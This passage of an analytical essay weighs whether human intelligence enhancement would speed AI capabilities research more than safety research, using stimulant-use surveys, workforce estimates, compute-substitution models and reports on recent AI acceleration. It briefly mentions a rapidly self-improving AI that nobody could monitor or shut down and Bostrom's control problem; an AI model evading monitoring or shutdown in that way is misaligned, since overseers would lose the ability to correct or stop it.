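AI systems already do a growing share of research, including research on AI, so AGI might exist before a child selected today grows up. Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be very confident that it will. In Benson-Tilsen's view, today's systems acquired most of their abilities by imitating human work, still need far more examples than people do, and are much worse at forming good new concepts. AI also speeds up coding, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't think coding limits the most important research.

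The claim about new concepts is becoming harder to defend. One commenter on the *FAQ* points out that leading models already produce strong technical results and that trial-and-error training can teach them skills nobody has demonstrated. The commenter expects the models of 2031 to be able to learn to set their own training tasks, and so to build their successors automatically. But this process might stay slow for many years, because each round of learning would require building a new model. Humans could still find a faster method first, so the comment doesn't rule out a role for enhanced people.

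Benson-Tilsen's other argument holds even if AGI will probably come soon. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. It would more likely than not arrive within 14 years, but there would be a 12.9 per cent chance of reaching year 40 without it and a 7.7 per cent chance of reaching year 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe from AGI in year 50, and work done now could bring this forward to year 40, that work would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of AGI, it would still cut the risk by about 1 point.

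The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of AGI in later decades. If that chance is a steady 20 per cent, the benefit shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point. But someone might put an 80 per cent chance on AGI within 15 years because current methods are working so well, and only 2 per cent a year after that if those methods fail. Safety in year 40 instead of year 50 is then worth 2.2 percentage points, more than twice as much as with a steady 10 per cent a year, even though both forecasts give AGI roughly an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years.

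The calculation also generously assumes that AGI is a catastrophe whenever it arrives before the solution, that enhanced people will find a solution, and that present work brings it forward by ten years. Moving the solution from year 50 to year 49 would reduce the risk by only 0.4 points in the 5 per cent case. More importantly, the calculation keeps the yearly chance of AGI the same whatever enhanced people work on. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges leaving out the ways enhancement could increase the risk, but if enhanced people sped up capabilities research, AGI would be more likely to arrive before year 40.

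Critics can also object that enhancement is a needlessly indirect route, since people could work on alignment now and an aligned AI could later develop enhancement faster and more safely than humans could. Benson-Tilsen replies that alignment is far too hard for this, and compares solving it within 15 years to the ancient Greeks reaching the Moon in that time. The *FAQ* also stresses how few people work on enhancement, and asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third trying to accelerate enhancement. This is a reasonable argument for some investment even if AGI will probably come soon. It is much weaker if alignment is merely difficult, because more safety researchers could then solve it before any selected child grew up.

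### What could affect AI work soon

Apart from AI assistants, only drugs and supplements are likely to affect how AI researchers think in the next 15 years. If each IQ point added 1 per cent to research output, and the effects of modafinil and methylphenidate carried over fully to IQ, b would be between 1.5 and 3 per cent. With the uptake and weights from the worked example, capabilities research would speed up by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent and safety research by 0.27 to 0.54 per cent.

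If AGI were 8 years away, the drugs would make it arrive 9 to 17 days sooner. Safety methods that were 10 years away would arrive 10 to 20 days sooner, so the gap between the two would shrink by a day or two. These figures may be too high, because the drugs might not help the best researchers, or might impair their work.

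## Who would use enhancement and which work they would choose

The worked example assumed that 40 per cent of capabilities researchers and 20 per cent of safety researchers use an enhancer. Surveys suggest both figures are far too high.

Uptake matters most for methods that adults can use in their current jobs. With embryo selection, the careers the children later choose matter more.

### How many researchers use enhancers

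In January 2008 *Nature* invited its readers to take an informal online survey about drugs that enhance thinking. *Poll results* (Maher, 2008) reported that one in five of the roughly 1,400 respondents had used such drugs without a medical reason, most often to improve concentration. Of these users, 62 per cent had taken methylphenidate, 44 per cent modafinil and 15 per cent beta blockers. Beta blockers steady the nerves before a talk, but they probably do little for the quality of someone's research.

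*Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* reports that critics soon complained of participation bias in the *Nature* poll, because people who use enhancement drugs may be keener to answer questions about them. If users were twice as likely as other readers to take part, the true share of users would be 11 per cent, not the 20 per cent found in the poll. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* cites a large survey of German university teachers and professors, in which a far lower share had ever used an enhancer than in the *Nature* poll.

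Embarrassment could bias surveys in the opposite direction. To get honest answers, some researchers use a randomised response method. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but researchers can still estimate how many people are users. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent are users. German student surveys of this type have produced estimates from 4 to 20 per cent, but the highest includes caffeine pills.

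The *Nature* poll also counted anyone who had ever used a drug, but the speed-up formula needs the share who use one regularly, which is much smaller. *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest* (Singh, Bard and Jackson, 2014) surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland. Fewer than 10 per cent had ever taken modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall (a mixture of amphetamines) for enhancement, and only 0.3 to 4 per cent were past regular users or current users. With 4 per cent uptake and a 3 per cent gain for each user, stimulants would make an AGI that was 8 years away arrive less than two days sooner. However, about a third of the students were interested in enhancement, so a safe drug that clearly worked could attract many more users.

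The little evidence available points against Altman's suggestion that fields with many young researchers would have higher uptake. Use in the *Nature* poll "did not differ greatly across age-groups", according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Do Scientists Cheat When They Brain-Dope?*. In the British and Irish survey, users were more likely to be older students.

None of these surveys compares AI researchers with other scientists, or capabilities researchers with safety researchers, and none singles out programmers. *To Dope or Not to Dope* (Maier, Liechti and colleagues, 2013) included a technical university, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich, but its students are only a rough stand-in for people at AI companies. More recent work has also concentrated on students. *The Prevalence of Pharmacological Neuroenhancement Among University Students* (Dietz, Werner and colleagues,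 2022) surveyed German students three times, before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. We therefore don't know whether capabilities or safety researchers use enhancement more, and in the worked example a difference of a few percentage points could decide which field gains more.

### What attracts very able people

Someone whose IQ was raised by embryo selection today would choose a career in the 2040s. The best available guide to that choice is what very able people choose now. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted Americans since 1971, includes a group with test scores that only about one child in 10,000 reaches. Few of them studied law, although it is a large and well-paid profession. This fits a guess in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that intelligent people prefer work that is individualistic, technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. But the study looked for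 mathematical talent in particular, and this group chose careers long before AI companies paid today's salaries, so we can't infer from it what share of enhanced people would go into AI.

OpenAI's 110 employees in London received an average of £2.3 million each in pay and shares in 2025, about twice as much as the year before and 58 times the median for full-time workers in the UK, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. Some of them work in sales or government affairs, but the largest packages go to AI researchers. Meta is rumoured to have offered some researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, but its spokesman denied that anyone had received one, according to 宁's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026).

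AI companies also pay well for people who are just starting out. Doctoral interns on the main AI projects at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Two years earlier, such interns earned about 10,000 yuan a month. Companies are recruiting from other disciplines too. The Atlantic counted more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US universities over the past few years, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*. They include mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and economists.

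Safety research can pay well too, at least at companies that do capabilities research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) mentions an OpenAI vacancy for a researcher on biological and chemical risks with a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. A gifted graduate who wants to be rich therefore doesn't have to choose capabilities research, though safety has far fewer jobs.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the recent growth of large-scale training research is a bad sign, because people have kept joining the field despite many public warnings about AI. Enhanced children who grow up aware of both the warnings and the salaries in AI might do the same. AI companies might also be better than anyone else at recruiting enhanced people. But Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, suspects that some able children turn to AI because they were lonely or unhappy at school and want an ambitious project they can pursue alone. If there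 were many more able children, they would have each other for company and might prefer to do science together. Benson-Tilsen calls this speculative and has no idea how common such cases are.

### How new talent would divide

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. These figures are sums of rough staff estimates for about 115 organisations, and most of the estimates are guesses based on websites and published work. The figures leave out people who do safety research elsewhere, including at many Chinese institutes. Later versions of the count have also raised the totals for past years. If this continues, the true figures for 2025 could be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

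Capabilities researchers are harder to count because many people at AI companies do other work, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* points out. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees when it planned to expand to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 7 per cent of OpenAI's vacancies and 12 per cent of Anthropic's in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 28 and 31 per cent. If OpenAI's employees had the same mix as its vacancies, about 315 of them would be researchers. That is probably too low, since sales teams were growing unusually fast.

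Capabilities research is still the larger field. Meta alone hired 778 research scientists in a year, more than the total number of technical safety researchers counted in 2025. The company also lost 785, according to 宁, so some of this hiring only moves people from one company to another.

Suppose there are 6,000 capabilities researchers and 600 technical safety researchers, and enhancement brings in 660 more people of average productivity. If they divide in the present proportions, 600 go into capabilities and 60 into safety, and both fields grow by 10 per cent. The two percentages would match whatever the true sizes of the fields were. Critics of enhancement therefore need to show more than that most enhanced people would work on capabilities. Safety research is so small that, with these numbers, it grows as fast as capabilities research if one newcomer in eleven joins it.

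However, newcomers may favour capabilities more than present researchers do. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21 per cent a year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports that OpenAI's total staff is growing by 70 per cent a year and Anthropic's is tripling, but those totals include sales teams. If the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 35 per cent a year, which is a guess, about one newcomer in 18 now chooses safety. The table applies the worked example's weights for thinking (0.5 in capabilities research and 0.9 in safety research) to different ways of dividing the 660.

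| Newcomers to capabilities and to safety | Capabilities speeds up by | Safety speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 60, as in the present workforce | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 623 and 37, as in recent growth | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 627 and 33, or one in 20 to safety | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 495 and 165, or one in four to safety | 4.0% | 24.4% |

The two fields speed up equally when about one newcomer in 19 chooses safety, which is close to the share guessed for recent growth. The result also depends on the weights. If thinking had a weight of 0.8 in capabilities research, the split in the second row would speed up capabilities by 8.2 per cent, much more than safety.

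The last row shows how much safety research could gain if enhanced people were even moderately more inclined to choose it. This assumes that the field could make good use of them, which it might struggle to do at present. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found 69 open roles in June 2026 at safety organisations with public hiring boards. Among the 11 that stated a minimum level of experience, the median was four years. The 80,000 Hours job board lists another 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but these include policy and security roles. Two decades would be long enough to create more jobs if there were funding for them.

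### Whether more intelligent people would decline to build AGI

Benson-Tilsen expects greater intelligence to change what people choose. Most leaders of capabilities research don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they understood that AGI would kill them. More intelligent people can more easily work out the consequences of what they know. Someone with a good intuition for exponential growth is already afraid of an epidemic at a thousand cases. Similarly, a more intelligent researcher might see sooner that nobody could monitor or shut down a system that was rapidly improving itself.

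Clever people are also good at deceiving themselves, particularly when their salaries depend on it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but thinks self-deception becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. For example, hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding can make even an invisible danger feel concrete, which is why people who know how HIV spreads recoil from a used needle.

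Capabilities researchers can now dismiss critics as people who know less about AI. tsvibt argues that this would be harder if many enhanced people who were obviously smarter and better informed than the researchers said that AGI must not be built. Such a consensus might discourage AGI research even if some other enhanced people worked on AGI.

All of this assumes that the danger is as great as Benson-Tilsen believes and that people who think clearly will see it. If the evidence allows reasonable disagreement, smarter people may still disagree. They might also see the danger and conclude that they are the right people to handle it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests this could happen because people used to being the smartest in the room could become overconfident about their ability to manage the risk.

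Muehlhauser considered a similar idea in his 2013 notes and doubted the effect would be large. He thought recognising the danger takes rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either keeps improving above an IQ of about 140. He knew too many people with high IQs who would welcome an AI that simply maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. He also cited research by the psychologist Keith Stanovich on how people can have a high IQ without being especially rational. He mentioned as a hopeful sign that atheism becomes more common above an IQ of 140, but a reader pointed out that his source only compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones. His doubts apply mainly to people who are already exceptional, since someone whose IQ rose from 100 to 130 would still be below 140.

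The cryptographer Wei Dai made a more direct challenge in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Supposing his own IQ to be 145, he calculated that about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is. He argued that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but Dai no longer accepted that as an excuse. He concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement might do little to improve strategic competence, which he considered humanity's main weakness, while creating more and harder problems.

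The figure of 11 million assumes that the average IQ is 100 everywhere. Another commenter objected to this, and Dai's revised estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million. Even by the lowest estimate, safety workers would make up only about one in 900 people with IQs above 145 if all 1,100 in the 2025 count had IQs that high.

But Dai's observation doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference. Hardly anyone at any level of intelligence works on AI risk, since 1,100 people is about one in seven million people worldwide. Most very intelligent people don't work on AI capabilities either. Benson-Tilsen's argument requires only that they decline to build AGI, which a mathematician worried about AI can do by staying in mathematics. A more informative test would be whether, among people who could have worked on either AI safety or capabilities, the abler ones chose safety more often.

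A stronger reason for doubt is that some people see great danger in AI and build it anyway. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of a serious risk that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack with "casualties potentially in the millions". Yet his company continues to develop some of the most capable models in the world. Benson-Tilsen could reply that Amodei would stop if he thought catastrophe was nearly certain, but then enhancement would have to convince people of that near certainty, and not just that the risk is serious.

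Benson-Tilsen called Dai's point a good question and tentatively answered that enhancement would still be very valuable, but that it would also be important to influence traits other than intelligence, for instance through good parenting, and to improve the intellectual culture in which enhanced children grow up. This is a substantial concession, because if upbringing and culture determine what the children do with their intelligence, greater intelligence doesn't by itself make them more likely to turn away from AGI.

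tsvibt has a more general reply to worries of this type. If society steers its ablest people into dangerous work, that is already a major source of risk, and correcting it may be so hard that it requires more intelligence. This is a good reason to study why able people choose capabilities research. It is a weaker reason to enhance people first, because they would choose their careers before anyone had corrected the problem.

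### Whether early users would be unusually reckless

There are several reasons to be cautious about enhancement, so its first users may be the least cautious people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* calls them "transgressive". Adults who enhanced themselves might be reckless, overconfident or too optimistic about technology, and so harder to talk out of building AGI. Parents who were early users might pass on these attitudes or enlist their children in a cause. A government that ignored international pressure over enhancement might also ignore rules on AI.

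Benson-Tilsen gives no data for any of this, and the surveys of stimulant users don't help much. Taking a prescription drug without a prescription is itself a minor transgression, and Singh and colleagues found that users were more likely to be male. We can't infer from either fact whether users prefer capabilities research to safety research. Any such preference should also weaken as a method becomes cheap, legal and common, because cautious people would then use it too.

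Early users of enhancement could favour safety work. Some of its keenest supporters, including Benson-Tilsen, want it because they fear AGI. One reader of Muehlhauser's notes suggested his institute should pay for its employees to use genetic enhancement once it was available, so they could raise very intelligent children who cared about making AI safe.

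## Whether AI research is short of ideas or of computing power

Altman's concern depends on AI research being limited by human thinking. In the worked example, a weak enhancer sped up capabilities research more than safety research only if the weight of thinking in capabilities research was above about 0.45.

### Where progress in AI comes from

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power (compute), find algorithms that achieve more with the same compute, or assemble better data. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, said that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. He guessed that everything else, which he called software progress, had driven about half of the improvement over the previous five years. Software progress includes changes made after a model's main training, such as improving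 the prompts or giving the model tools. Some of these changes helped more on particular tasks than five times as much training compute would have, and researchers could often devise them without large experiments.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of better algorithms and better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative public training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains are worth about 5.5 doublings of compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would have doubled 12 times over those six years and would account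 for roughly two-thirds of the progress.

Software's true share is probably higher, because the experiment left out everything after the main training. It also starts two years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, so it leaves out the gains from an idea of that importance. The large contribution from data somewhat weakens the view that AI research is short of ideas. Filtering billions of web pages well takes ingenuity, but much of the work is laborious, and a higher IQ might not help with it much.

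Some of the credit for progress can't be divided between ideas and computing power, because many algorithms are useful only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but 75 per cent in a run 100,000 times as large. Someone would have to think of such a design, but it would be nearly worthless without the compute for large runs.

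Good ideas don't seem to be running out quickly, since more research effort still brings large gains. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates that in three areas of AI, the efficiency of algorithms grew 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as the research effort behind them. But research effort includes both people and experiments, so we can't tell from these estimates which of the two is scarce.

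### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists can infer the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how companies respond to prices. Suppose researchers' pay doubles while the price of compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, a company that wants the most research for its money will use twice as much compute per researcher, so pay's share of its budget won't change. With an elasticity of 2, it will use four times as much, because compute can do much of what the researchers did. With an elasticity of zero, the ratio of compute to researchers won't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and a surplus of either is useless.

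The table shows the speed-up factor for a field whose compute stays fixed and in which thinking has a weight of 0.5.

| Elasticity | Thinking rises by 10% | Thinking doubles | Thinking rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.050 | 1.47 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a weak enhancer, the elasticity matters only if it is zero or very close to zero, because then even a small gain in thinking is wasted. Unfortunately, the main attempt to estimate it for AI companies produced results matching both the top and bottom rows of the table.

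*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first model, whose inputs are researchers and raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

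The same data can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it. A company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so the elasticity is 2. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. The elasticity is therefore zero if we measure experiments instead, because a tenfold change in their price has not changed the ratio of experiments to researchers.

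Neither model is safe to rely on. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the first estimate, but it changed it completely. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Newer work has refined the theory more than the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats researchers, experiments, training and running finished models as separate possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the bottleneck in experiments to future research.

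The choice of model depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they already extrapolate from very small ones and could get better at it. Greater intelligence might help. If more able researchers could learn as much from experiments half the size, they could run twice as many on the same chips, and compute would limit progress less.

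In his 2023 talk, Davidson called slow, expensive experiments the strongest objection to very rapid progress, but suggested ways around them. Researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop an experiment once the answer is clear, or spend weeks extracting more from the results. He was discussing abundant AI workers, but enhanced people could do the same. They would still have to wait for the main training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more.

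### What researchers and laboratories report

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers how much faster they would progress with more colleagues or with more compute. The nearest substitute is a judgement by Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast.

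This would also be true if compute were a severe bottleneck, so it does not show that thinking is scarce. A field can depend heavily on the researchers it has and still gain little from making them more intelligent. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, ten times as much thinking makes the field only 1.82 times as fast, whereas a tenth as much makes it 5.5 times slower.

A company whose capacity for thinking grew suddenly would be a better test, and Anthropic may be one, since its AI systems now do much of its research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, drew on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The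 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. That would count against an elasticity of zero. He adds that the evidence doesn't test the more moderate view he finds plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

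Even his limited conclusion may be too strong, because training compute differs from the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. With these weights, labour alone would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress, but only twice as productive if research compute doubled too. Allowing for extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half.

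Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 is a modelling choice made with AI companies in mind, not a measurement. It is above the tie point of 0.45, so in the worked example capabilities research would speed up by 2.18 per cent, compared with 1.80 per cent for safety research.

The acceleration may also have had little to do with the amount of labour. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of AI ability began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems step by step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the early acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same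 change arriving later. If so, one good idea sped up progress by about as much as METR's whole estimated speed-up. But Anthropic benefited fully only about a year after OpenAI had shown that the idea worked, so something other than a shortage of ideas was probably holding Anthropic back.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Their loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies normally keep these figures secret, but he hoped the industry would agree on limits based on loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are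 natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and that of the model at 0.76 to a choice between 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

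Loss falls whether a company uses more compute, better algorithms or better data, so the curve can't show which of them caused the acceleration, or whether it came from a sudden increase in thinking, especially by AI systems.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it trained a model that, according to its president Greg Brockman, brought two years of research to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing power that had built up in the meantime. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes the acceleration look much less dramatic. Going from 0.91 in early 2023 to 0.76 in 2026 is an average fall of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate and not seven times.

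According to gw, researchers had useful ideas that didn't improve results until OpenAI could train a suitable model. More ideas would have added to the backlog. But more intelligent engineers might have fixed the pretraining problems sooner, so the episode doesn't show that every part of the company had enough good thinking.

The record has other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested its models on a small dataset and that the curve may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. A bigger problem is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the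 frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

Someone who judged AI research by OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no progress between GPT-4 and late 2025, while reasoning models were transforming the field, and then a sevenfold acceleration in 2026. But two general indices of AI ability continued much as before in 2026. METR has tentatively suggested that the indices don't show the acceleration because models differ in how well they use longer answers, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

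### Exploratory and large-scale research

All of this evidence comes from the companies with the most compute or from small-scale reproductions of their methods. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, it is mostly about large-scale training research and has little bearing on exploratory research.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* predicts that enhancement would speed up exploratory research directly, because that research is held back by the need for very difficult ideas. Cooperation could speed it up further. Exploratory researchers work in many small, separate groups, and some problems might be solved only once enough groups combined their ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research has more of this unused potential than alignment research because far more people do it.

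Large-scale training research depends less on difficult ideas, so it would gain less directly from enhancement. Benson-Tilsen expects it to benefit mainly because its successes bring in money, and the money and prestige attract recruits. Enhancement could also speed up this research even if no one in the field were enhanced. Leaders of AI companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and a government might hurry because a rival was enhancing its citizens and not sharing the method.

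Large-scale research is also easier to regulate than exploratory research once a law exists. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips, which uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, so inspectors can find it. The companies involved are few and easy to identify. Exploratory research leaves no such traces. Regulators would struggle to detect it or even to define it, because a theory of how minds learn might look like neuroscience or mathematics until someone built a system with it. Benson-Tilsen adds that large-scale research has its own protections, because high pay weakens any social stigma and a few rich companies can lobby effectively. A law restricting it may therefore be harder to pass.

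The estimates for AI companies loosely fit the claim about large-scale research. Suppose enhancement tripled the effective thinking in both large-scale and exploratory research, and thinking had a weight of 0.55 in large-scale research, as Greenblatt has it, and 0.9 in exploratory research. With an elasticity of 0.5, large-scale research would become 1.58 times as fast and exploratory research 2.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 2.58, they would become 2.0 and 2.8 times as fast. Exploratory research gains more in both cases because thinking has a higher weight in it, but the 0.9 is a guess, and we have no data on exploratory research comparable to Whitfill and Wu's.

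Algorithms that save more compute at larger scales count against a weight that high. If an idea saves 10 per cent of the compute on a small machine and 75 per cent in a data centre, someone working at home may discard it as a minor improvement. Exploratory researchers would still need large experiments to tell which of their ideas were good, and even a brilliant researcher might have to join a company to make much difference. This would also make the work easier to regulate, because the decisive experiments would take place in data centres that inspectors could find.

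How much the distinction matters depends on when enhancement arrives. Benson-Tilsen thinks that large-scale research is more likely to produce a sudden leap at any given moment, but that exploratory research is more likely to contribute to AGI in the long run. If large-scale training produces AGI before children selected today start work in the 2040s, they will be too late to affect when it arrives. Even AI systems that only matched expert researchers would make extra human intelligence less important, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

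If AGI still hasn't arrived in the 2040s, one likely reason is that large-scale methods lacked some essential idea. A shortage of ideas would then be limiting AI progress much more than it appears to today, and greatly enhancing human intelligence would speed up AI more than we would expect from present data. Another possible reason is that governments had restricted the largest training runs. Exploratory work could continue under such restrictions, so enhanced researchers might speed up the part of the field that the rules didn't cover.

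## Whether safety research gains more or less from higher intelligence

The worked example gave thinking a weight of 0.9 in safety research, a figure nobody has measured. It reflects a view of AI safety as a mostly theoretical problem in which money and computers help little. Even people who hold that view disagree about whether greater intelligence would help safety research more than capabilities research.

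### Where time can't replace ability

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes safety research as work on the "control problem", which is how to control an AI far more intelligent than people. He separates state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as the chance of a great war between rival powers, adds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and depends mostly on how well people have prepared for it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

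Bostrom thinks the ongoing risks of the world's present state are low enough that reaching superintelligent AI ten years later would add little danger. The most important question is therefore whether enhancement would leave people better or worse prepared for that transition.

The answer depends on whether people prepare through experience or foresight. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Countries would need time to learn to live in peace, and if higher intelligence did little to speed up that learning, enhancement would "burn the fuse faster". But solving the control problem takes foresight and theoretical insight, because nobody can learn from an uncontrolled superintelligence until it is too late. If AI arrives ten years early only because all intellectual work has gone faster, people will have done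 as much safety work by then as they would have done by the later date.

On the argument so far, enhancement is neutral between AI development and safety. Bostrom thinks it would favor safety, because time can replace ability more easily in some tasks than in others. AI developers can make up for a lack of brilliance with experiments, but he sees only a limited role for trial and error in work on control. He adds that abler people are more likely to see why the problem matters and would be better at improvising at the critical moment. Dai's observation that most of the world's cleverest people ignore AI risk counts against the claim that abler people are more likely to see why it matters, but not against the claim about trial and error.

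Bostrom calls his conclusion tentative. He repeated it in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he accepted that enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner but still thought it better, on balance, for more competent humans to oversee the transition. He was right that experiments would drive AI development. He also thought they would matter little for safety, which was reasonable in 2014, when nobody had a system much like the ones he feared, but is more doubtful now.

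### Whether safety needs people who don't yet exist

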